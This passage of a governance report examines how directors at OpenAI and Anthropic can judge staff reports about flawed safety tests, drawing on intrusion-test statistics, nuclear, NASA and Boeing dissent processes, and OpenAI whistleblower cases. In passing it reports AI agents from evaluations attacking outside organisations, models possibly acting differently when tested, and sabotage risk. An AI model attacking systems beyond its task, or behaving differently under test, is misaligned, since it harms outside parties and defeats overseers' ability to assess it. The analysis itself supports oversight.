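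Directors who receive a report that OpenAI breached its safety framework would also need to know which framework the reporter meant, because OpenAI has two. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which is narrower than its older Preparedness Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI models. According to the coalition, the Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one largely covers models it releases. A team that skipped a required test on an internal model might therefore breach only the Preparedness Framework, and only a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53.

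OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can do more than check whether staff followed procedure. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), it can require safeguards or halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these powers with OpenAI before they let the company restructure in October 2025. The directors could therefore accept that everyone had followed the rules and still stop a launch because they believed the researcher who raised the concern, though it is unclear whether they would know enough to make that judgment.

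### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

When OpenAI (2024) formed the committee in May 2024, one of the four directors who led it was the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), from that September, names a new chair and three other members, and Altman is no longer among them. The OpenAI Foundation announced a further member, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. If none of the earlier four has left, the committee has five members:

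- Zico Kolter, the chair, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board, OpenAI highlighted his work on AI safety and on automated ways to test how robust models are.
- Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.
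- Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who once led the National Security Agency. OpenAI (2024) appointed him for his knowledge of cybersecurity.
- Adam D'Angelo co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora and is its chief executive.
- Nicole Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's board committee is unusually well equipped to judge a complaint about an intrusion test. Kolter studies how to test models, Nakasone knows how attackers get into networks, and Christiano has worked on evaluations of this kind. Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher until Christiano joined. The committee would be less equipped to judge a complaint about a biological weapons test, because OpenAI's announcements describe no biologist among its members.

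### Where the committee stands, and what it hears

Since the 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds the models. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission (to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity), not shareholders' returns.

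The committee is less separate from the company than this sounds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the two boards as virtually identical and says that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Kolter was the exception, because he sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe the Group's meetings. Fortune (2025) reported that the two states had made his oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI. Christiano is also only an observer at the Group, so he appears to be the second Foundation-only director that the states demanded by late October 2026.

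The Foundation also has a financial reason to prefer faster releases. It holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition worries that this could bias the SSC's release decisions.

Kolter gave the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had many other times asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the chair's own account, and he didn't say which models the committee delayed or why. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or the 2024 document that apparently sets out its powers.

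Most of what the directors know comes from the company. OpenAI's leadership briefs them on the safety evaluations for major releases, and they also receive regular reports on technical assessments and meet safety and security staff. But the Foundation also has a formal right to the information it needs for its mission, including access to OpenAI's models and employees, and the Group must provide, at no cost, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The SSC could probably use those rights to have someone run the intrusion test another 90 times.

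A board committee may have no staff or advisers of its own to ask. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the Group, although it had hired staff to make grants. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are all part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is "not a research organization" and described the Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The SSC may have advisers that OpenAI has never mentioned, but OpenAI could easily disclose them.

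Board members with technical expertise can assess a safety concern only if someone tells them about it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Two weeks later, agents from OpenAI's evaluations attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Kolter and Nakasone would surely have understood the June warning, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about it.

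OpenAI's earlier board, which included the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, had a similar problem. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes.

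### Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the main oversight roles to the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a specialist committee. The director who knows most about AI is probably Dario Amodei, who did AI research before becoming chief executive. He also approves the Risk Reports, so in the researcher's case he would be judging his own decision. At OpenAI, by contrast, Kolter and Christiano have technical knowledge and hold no executive role.

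The Trust has mostly chosen business leaders as directors, including Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know software well, but neither made his career testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. In mid-2025 the trustees came mainly from global health, philanthropy and national security policy. That background could help them weigh how much risk the public should bear, but it would help less with a dispute over how the evaluation team ran an intrusion test. The directors and trustees may have changed since then, particularly around Anthropic's stock market listing.

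Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already create. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that the company could also have required board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They expect this to add little burden and make the company more accountable. They are probably right, but having to approve a Risk Report doesn't teach directors how to judge it.

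Lay directors at Anthropic therefore need outside help, and the RSP seldom guarantees it. The RSP requires an independent review only for some "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. An intrusion test is likely to matter well before a model reaches it.

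The Trust's right to request a review may be its most useful power in a technical dispute, because a trustee who can't tell whether ten attempts were enough can have an outside expert assess that.

### What "0 out of 10" tells a director

Suppose the directors see a slide that reads "Network intrusion: 0 out of 10". A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts would still produce that result about 60% of the time (0.95^10), but it would fail 100 attempts in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). An attacker who let the model try 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

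The table shows how much the directors could learn from longer tests. A success rate counts as plausible here if a model with that rate would have at least a 5% chance of failing every attempt.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Chance of this result if the true success rate is 5% | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
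| 200 | 0.004% | 1.5% |

The evaluation team would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% success rate by this standard.

How a director should interpret test results also depends on their prior beliefs. Suppose a director thought before the test that the model was equally likely to have a 5% success rate or no ability. After ten straight failures, the director should put the chance of the 5% rate at about 37%. After 100, that chance falls below 1%.

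None of this arithmetic takes any knowledge of hacking. A lay director who hears "0 out of 10" would have to ask:

- What success rate would worry us, and how often would a model with that rate fail all ten attempts?
- Were the attempts really independent, or did the model fail ten times for the same reason?
- How close did the best attempt come?
- Did the model have the tools, time and prompting that a determined attacker would give it?
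- Who at the company disagrees with the conclusion, and what is their best argument?
- How long would 100 attempts take, and what would we lose by waiting?

The director can check the answer about success rates with a calculator, but if the evaluation team says it gave the model all the tools and prompting a real attacker would have, a lay director can't tell whether that is true. Running more attempts won't help if a flaw in the test makes them all fail. For example, if the time limit is too short for any break-in to succeed, the next slide will show 0 successes in 100 attempts, which will look much more convincing than it should.

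Anthropic's marginal-risk decisions can need even more data, because the directors have to compare two models. Suppose a competitor's model succeeds on 2% of attempts and Anthropic's on 5%. Testers would need nearly 600 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need access to the competitor's model with its safeguards off, which the competitor is unlikely to give. In practice, directors who approve such a decision will rely on the executives' argument rather than a measured difference.

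### The case for lay directors

Lay directors can hold the release and tell the researcher and the evaluation team to agree on a better test, so the directors don't have to decide which side is right. If the original ten attempts took a day, another 90 would take nine days on the same machines, and the result would probably settle most of the argument.

Committee members can hire an expert or put the question to an outside organisation that already assesses the lab's models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that outside organisations now assess the company's models and safeguards from within. Judges and juries decide technical cases this way, by listening to experts on both sides. A lawyer on the committee who has spent years questioning confident witnesses may notice an evasive answer sooner than an engineer would.

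Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed releases many times, which fits this argument. But Kolter is an expert who knows which data to ask for and can judge the answers, so the SSC's record under him is weak evidence of how a committee without an expert would do.

There seems to be no comparable research on AI companies' boards, but economists have studied audit committees for decades. Those committees also oversee specialists, and many of their members have never worked as accountants. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 companies of similar size in the same industries that did not. Restatements were less likely at companies where an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board or the audit committee. Board or committee independence alone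 was unrelated to restatements.

This is evidence against the idea that independent lay directors are enough, but it isn't proof, because a company that recruits an expert director may also be more careful in other ways. The comparison with AI is also loose. Accountants have detailed standards, and a restatement eventually shows that someone made a mistake. In AI, there is no agreed number of attempts for an intrusion test, and a lab may not learn that its test was wrong until somebody uses the model in an attack.

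The kind of expertise also seems to matter. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) studied how share prices moved over three days when US companies appointed 702 outside directors who joined their audit committees. Prices rose when the new director had accounting expertise but did not react when the director had only broader financial experience, such as running a company. Share prices reflect what investors expected, not how well the directors did their job. Still, the result suggests caution about treating a successful technology executive as an expert on AI evaluations.

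### The case against them

Hiring experts helps only if the directors choose them. In the SSC's normal work, company leaders brief the committee, and when Compliance handles a report, it finds the subject experts. The experts who the directors are told "reviewed the concern" may therefore be colleagues of the evaluation team. A court would hear from experts on both sides, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises the researcher a chance to address the directors. If a lay committee hears only from management, it may get wrong answers that all agree with each other, even if it asks excellent questions.

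The committee may also have taken part in the disputed decision, since it oversees major releases. In 2024 the SSC reviewed the safety evaluation results for OpenAI's o1 model and the criteria the company had used to judge whether it was fit to launch. If the researcher's report arrives after a review like that, the directors have already seen "0 out of 10" and let the release go ahead. Kolter's expertise would then be less reassuring, because he would be checking whether he had missed something himself.

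Adding one expert to a lay committee doesn't remove the problem. A specialist in how models resist attack may know little about growing viruses, and outside their field they are close to being a lay director. The other members may also stop asking questions because they assume the expert has covered everything.

Research on audit committees suggests that expert directors need standing as well as knowledge. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2014) found fewer accounting irregularities and other signs of earnings manipulation when the committee had both financial expertise and high status relative to the company's executives. An SSC chair who can delay a release has considerable standing, but a junior adviser who briefs the committee once a quarter would have much less, even with the same knowledge.

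Expert directors aren't always more cautious. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis, and their shares did worse during it. One explanation is that directors who understood the risks also understood that shareholders could profit from them. OpenAI's directors must ignore such profits in safety decisions, so the comparison may not hold for the SSC. It fits Anthropic better, whose shares now trade publicly.

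Even well-informed specialists with no stake in the company disagree about AI risk or can't give precise answers. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates that the risk of rapidly advancing AI leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He describes the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that could produce precise or stable estimates. Another expert could look at the same evidence and choose numbers several times higher or lower.

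If Kolter and Christiano disagreed about a report, the committee's other three members could decide the matter, and none of them is an AI researcher. Sometimes they could rely on a test instead of choosing which expert to believe. Suppose one specialist thinks the model succeeds on 1% of intrusion attempts and the other thinks 5%. At a 1% success rate, the model would fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 37% of the time, compared with about 0.6% of the time at a 5% rate, so 100 straight failures would favour the lower estimate by roughly 60 to 1. The three directors would only need to ask both specialists to agree on the test before anyone runs it.

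If two specialists disagree about whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, there may be no test that can settle the dispute. More testing would then give them more results to disagree about. The directors would have to decide how much risk to accept while the dispute remains open, and on that question an AI researcher has no more authority than a lawyer or a general.

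## How do other high-hazard fields get expert judgement on a dissenting report?

Directors who can't settle a technical dispute can refer it to people with the expertise to do so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA both have written procedures for this when one of their own experts objects to a decision. By contrast, after two Boeing airliners crashed, shareholders sued the company's directors, alleging that they had no proper system for hearing about safety.

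Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, compared the dissent channels of six US agencies. Some channels only tell leaders that somebody disagrees, while others investigate the issue and reach a conclusion. The second kind exists mostly where the disagreements are technical. OpenAI's safety track is the first kind, even though it also receives technical disputes.

### The nuclear regulator's panels

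The NRC licenses and inspects civilian reactors. An NRC engineer who thinks the agency has got a safety question wrong can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), a written objection to a position the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. Contractors and almost all employees can use the DPO programme, though they should normally try informal discussion first (NRC, 2023).

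The filer explains what is wrong with the NRC's position, how much it matters and what the NRC should do instead. The filer can also list possible reviewers in order of preference. The NRC then sets up a panel, normally of three people, including one from that list. The chair normally comes from outside the office that must answer the objection, and is never the filer's boss or their boss's boss. The members must know enough to evaluate the claim, and the NRC leaves out anyone who helped form the disputed position where possible. The panel can also consult outside experts, such as those at national laboratories.

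Before starting its review, the panel writes a short summary of the dispute and asks the filer to agree to it. This would greatly help the researcher with the ten attempts. If the summary read "Did the right executives approve the launch?", the researcher could point out that the complaint was about whether the model can break into a network.

The panel sends its report to a senior manager, who gives the filer a written decision with reasons. This manager normally runs the office that produced the disputed document and can reject the panel's conclusions, which is the weak point of the process. But the filer should also get a copy of the panel's report, so a manager who rejects it has to explain why to someone who has read it.

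An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the NRC's executive director for operations. Contractors can't appeal. Once the case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, and managers decide whether to release it and what to redact. In NRC (2014), the agency said that none of the similar agencies it had looked at made summaries of their decisions public.

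The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept anonymous differing professional opinions. A filer who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the objection and relay messages between the filer and the panel. The panel therefore always has someone who can answer its questions, which a lab's anonymous hotline can't guarantee.

#### How long it takes

| Step | NRC's goal in 2023, in business days |
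|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick informal solution | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's review and report | 75 |
| Written decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The goal for an appeal was another 77 business days. This process could be far too slow for a decision that applies only for a short time. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona that lost one of its two emergency generators to an explosion. Its licence let it run for ten days in that condition, and the owner asked to extend this to 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed DPOs. Under the 2023 goals, a DPO filed on the day of the explosion would have been decided about four months after the 62 days ran out.

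In March 2026 the NRC cut the goal to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks each objection by its importance to safety and frees reviewers from their other work. Congress and the White House had pressed it to move faster. The NRC says the reviews will be just as thorough, but when it announced the change it had tried the new process on only two cases, both non-concurrences. The goal for the panel's report alone used to be 75 days, so the NRC will have to either remove a lot of waiting or cut back the reviews themselves.

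#### Whether staff trust it

NRC staff use the DPO and non-concurrence processes about ten times a year or less in total, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. When the NRC surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there in 2014, nine replied. Eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and independent enough, and seven said the process added value to the final decision. This is encouraging, but the survey left out filers who had quit, and they may have been the unhappiest.

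The results of another survey from the same year look much worse. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three-quarters of the staff surveyed said they had received poor performance reviews after raising objections. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before deciding, compared with seven of the nine DPO filers. The two surveys therefore probably reached different people. The NRC's inspector general substantiated several complaints about performance reviews.

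Utility Dive reported that everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of DPO users felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. So few people took part in such surveys that the NRC withheld the numbers to protect their identities, according to its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In its own study, the agency accepted that fear of reprisal may keep staff quiet, but did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive.

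That fear could matter more than the quality of the panels. Harrison (2018) points out in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that a correct objection improves a decision only if somebody files it and the process reaches the right answer. Suppose half the staff with a correct objection file it, and panels recognise 80% of those. The agency then fixes 40% of the mistakes its staff have noticed. It would fix 50% with perfect panels, but 80% with the existing panels if everyone filed.

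Harrison, who reviewed the programme for the NRC, also reports that the people he interviewed widely agreed it would be worth having even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. They may well deserve one, but it would be hard to tell whether a safety process worked if it never changed anything.

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers who saw film of the launch wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images, none of which succeeded.

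Managers had asked whether the engineers had a mandatory need for the pictures, and the engineers couldn't show one without seeing the damage. The investigators concluded that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by expecting engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email about the refusal but never sent it. He told the investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

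The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority to set technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's safety staff had depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check, and the recommendation was meant to fix this.

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. The projects they oversee do not fund them, and a project manager needs their formal agreement to accept certain safety risks. NASA's rules for space flight programmes also include a path for formal dissent. The two sides jointly write down which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, and send this to the next level of management. The dissenter receives a documented decision and can appeal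 as far as NASA's Administrator. If time is short, they can present the case orally first.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, himself an engineer, heard their reasons and overruled them. They didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right, since most risky flights succeed. But this time the person who decided to launch had heard the objection from the people best placed to make it.

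### Boeing's missing link to the board

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee safety. The court had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, so its ruling did not establish that they were.

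According to that account, Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Managers were not required to report to the board on safety. They did so when they chose to, and mostly passed on favourable news. Some managers had seen warning signs that did not reach the board.

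The court treated safety as "mission critical" for an aircraft maker. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring such a risk, though they don't have to answer every engineering question correctly. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, and the company agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for certain employees' concerns and to add a director with relevant technical or safety experience. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors could face a similar claim if they had no system for hearing about dangerous models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would make such a claim against its directors harder to bring.

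Boeing also had trouble with how employees first reported concerns. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration on Congress's orders reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that employees were confused about which reporting system to use and when, which might discourage them from reporting. Many preferred to tell their manager. In some cases, the managers who decided an employee's pay and promotion also investigated that employee's safety concerns.

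AI labs could easily repeat the first of these mistakes. An Anthropic employee with doubts about a test might use the noncompliance process, the unpublished whistleblowing policy, feedback on a Risk Report or a conversation with an outside evaluator. Each suits a slightly different complaint. If employees could take any concern to a single intake desk for routing, they would not have to guess which channel to use.

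### What a lab could copy

Suppose a lab used the NRC's method for the ten-attempts complaint. It might pick a statistician from another evaluation team, an outside security tester and one person from the researcher's list. They could report that, after ten failures, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, and recommend 90 more attempts. The executive in charge of the launch could reject the recommendation, but would have to give the researcher a written reason, and the researcher could appeal to someone more senior.

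Under their published processes, OpenAI consults subject experts and Anthropic documents its findings, but neither company promises the researcher a written answer to the technical claim from an independent reviewer. Harrison found a useful rule at the US Food and Drug Administration, where a decision maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. Either lab could adopt that rule without hiring anyone.

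Panels would not cost much. If a lab had ten such disputes a year and each took three reviewers two working weeks, the reviews would take 300 working days, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. Delaying a launch would probably cost more, though a panel could often start while the model was still in testing.

The appeal matters most when the first decision maker is implicated. NASA's path handles this better than the NRC's because a dispute goes to the next level of management from the start. Neither path solves the problem of a top leader who has already made up their mind.

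### The nearest counterparts at AI labs

Outside experts already look at some of the labs' safety work. The table compares these arrangements with an NRC panel from the point of view of an employee who wants a technical judgement.

| | Can an employee's report reach it? | Can the experts see the evidence? | Who must answer the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC panel | Yes | Yes | A senior manager, in writing |
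| Third Opinion | Only as a question without confidential details | No | The expert may, but the lab has no duty to |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Indirectly | Yes | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Probably, in conversation | In many cases | Nobody |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Directly only from staff on an approved list | In the areas they assess | Nobody |

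#### Third Opinion

Insiders can already ask outside experts questions anonymously through AIWI's Third Opinion service, and they help choose the experts, as a filer does at the NRC. The service is probably most useful before an insider files a report. The researcher could ask an expert to check the argument about ten failures before putting it in a report to Compliance. If the expert explained why the worry was mistaken, the researcher might drop it without having accused anyone.

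However, the expert never sees the test itself. A lab could fix this by approving a few outside experts in advance, binding them to secrecy and letting staff consult them without asking a manager. Employees would then get an informed second opinion. The experts would have to be free to disagree with the lab without losing the work.

#### External review under Anthropic's RSP

An outside reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report is closer to an NRC panel, because the reviewer examines the actual evidence. Williams and Freund note that the reviewer also assesses whether Anthropic's redactions materially change the report's conclusions. But they expect such reviews to be rare, and say this leaves Anthropic to grade its own homework in the meantime. Anthropic responds that no well-established organisations exist to do this work more widely. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create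 them by promising to use them.

In a pilot in October 2025, before version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with a review by the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR agreed with the main conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. The researcher wants this kind of written technical answer, but METR was reviewing the company's own report, and no employee's complaint had prompted the review.

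An employee's objection could reach a reviewer if a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust read about the ten attempts in the internal feedback and requested a review, but the employee can't require this. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with its regular-clearance staff, which helps because they can see whether the report left out the number of attempts.

#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Both arrangements had begun by late autumn. OpenAI said it was "committed to embedding external assessors" in a statement that also defended its dismissal of three researchers who had worked with outside safety organisations (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

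METR's staff at Anthropic are probably the best existing audience for the researcher, since employees can talk to them about most subjects. OpenAI limits private conversations with its assessors, so its arrangement is a poor way to raise a concern, though it may still work well as a check on the company.

Neither company has said that its evaluators must record an employee's concern, investigate it or reply. The evaluators can decide that something else is more urgent, and they may be right, since an evaluator with a few staff at a large lab can't follow up every doubt about every test. Requiring the compliance team to offer them each disputed safety judgement would be a small change that made them far more useful here. The evaluators could choose which judgements to review and send their conclusions to both the employee and the board.

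NASA's experience suggests another weakness. Embedded evaluators depend on the lab for access, much as the shuttle's safety staff depended on the programme for money. A lab that disliked the evaluators' conclusions could decline to renew the arrangement. The evaluators also lack a NASA technical authority's power to withhold agreement to a risk.

### What does not carry over

A nuclear engineer can often compare a decision with an agreed number, such as the ten days in Palo Verde's licence. Nobody has agreed how many attempts an intrusion test needs or what success rate is too high. A panel could tell a lab how little ten failed attempts prove, but it would have no standard for deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

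NASA's engineers didn't have a good standard for judging the foam either. They used a computer model that earlier engineers had calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across, which ended most of the argument. So when a dispute can be tested, a panel at an AI lab might do best to specify an experiment and use the results to settle it, especially since running 90 more intrusion attempts is much easier than photographing a shuttle in orbit.

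Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The NRC is a public agency, and anyone can request its records under freedom of information law. A lab can't publish a detailed account of how its model nearly broke into a network, and it would also want to protect methods that competitors could copy. But it could publish how many technical disputes its panels reviewed, their general subjects, and how often the lab changed something as a result. Harrison reports that the Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

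The people who review a dispute at the NRC work for an agency that earns no profit from letting a reactor run, whereas a lab's employees may own shares whose value depends on the launch in dispute. Choosing reviewers from another team helps a lot at the NRC but would help less at a lab, so at least one of the lab's reviewers should come from outside. Suitable outsiders are scarce, and many have worked for a lab or hope to.

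Even the NRC's new goal of 11 to 21 business days is too slow for a researcher who finds a problem ten days before a launch. The non-concurrence process and NASA's dissent path suit that case better, because both deal with an objection while the decision is still open. A lab could require the launch memo to include any unresolved technical objection, with a written reply, before an executive signs it. A slower panel would still be useful after the launch, since a lab can add safeguards to a model or withdraw it from sale. But a lab can't recall weights it has released for download, so the panel would have to finish before their release.

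## What happened when staff took concerns upward, and what do the figures show?

The NRC publishes some of its dissent files, so outsiders can sometimes see who objected, what the reviewers thought and how the manager replied. AI labs publish nothing like this. Most of what outsiders know about concerns at the labs comes from court testimony, leaks and people who have lost their jobs.

The public cases are a poor sample because an employee whose concern led to a better test has little reason to tell a reporter, and may not be free to. All five cases below come from OpenAI, which may have more of these disputes than other labs or may just get more press coverage.

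| Who raised it | Concern | Who heard it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff, 2023 | Sam Altman's honesty, including about safety reviews | Independent directors | The board removed Altman, who returned within five days |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2023 | Weak security against foreign spies | Company leaders, then some directors | OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 |
| A product policy executive | Harm from ChatGPT's "adult mode", and weak child-protection safeguards | People inside the company | OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 |
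| Two employees, 2026 | Poor monitoring of new models during tests | Executives | The tests went on, and models attacked other organisations |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, 2026 | Mainly the loss of the ability to monitor models' reasoning | Colleagues, executives and at least one director | OpenAI dismissed them around 1 October |

### The complaints before Altman's removal

In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever described the memo under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to a 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, one complaint was that Altman had told Murati the legal department saw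 no need for GPT-4 Turbo to go through the company's safety board, but the top lawyer didn't recall saying so.

OpenAI had no anonymous hotline then, and Sutskever didn't need one because he sat on the board. He still sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

The directors removed Altman on 17 November. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever and two of the directors who had voted with him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

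The complaint reached people with the power to act, and they acted on it, but they couldn't keep their decision in place. They had told staff very little about their reasons. Sutskever also testified that he had relied on Murati for parts of their evidence and hadn't checked those parts with the other people involved, a weakness that an ordinary investigation might have fixed.

People still dispute how much the affair had to do with safety. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Two months later, Toner said in an interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both accounts could be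 partly right, because directors would lose trust in Altman if they thought he had misled them about safety processes. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm dealt with that complaint.

OpenAI announced its anonymous hotline, its first formal channel, alongside the review's conclusions. The hotline therefore came out of a case in which the company's most senior technical staff had thought it unsafe to complain openly.

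### Aschenbrenner's security memo

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned colleagues in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that Chinese spies could get into the company and learn how its technology worked. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he shared the memo with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4.

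In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's HR department formally warned him for taking the security memo to the board. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

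OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. It also said it had dealt with the break-in and told the board about it before he joined. If so, the directors already knew about the break-in, but he gave them a researcher's opinion that the company's defences were too weak.

His account of the warning matters today because an employee who emailed a memo to the board could cite OpenAI's general protection for good-faith reports, but not a published rule that allows the email.

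Later events support part of his argument. According to The Indian Express, staff had been warning about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' accounts with the help of an Anthropic model and reached that repository. The next month, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

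The break-in does not show that China had infiltrated OpenAI. The company also says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories and that the shared one contains no model weights. But if outsiders could get that far in 2026, the staff who had warned for years that outsiders could get in are hard to dismiss. OpenAI might have moved the engineers sooner if someone independent had examined those warnings when they arrived.

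### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the executive who led its product policy work. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to Demand Progress' summary of a Wall Street Journal report (*OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws*, 2026). Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI laws, presents the dismissal as a consequence of the warning.

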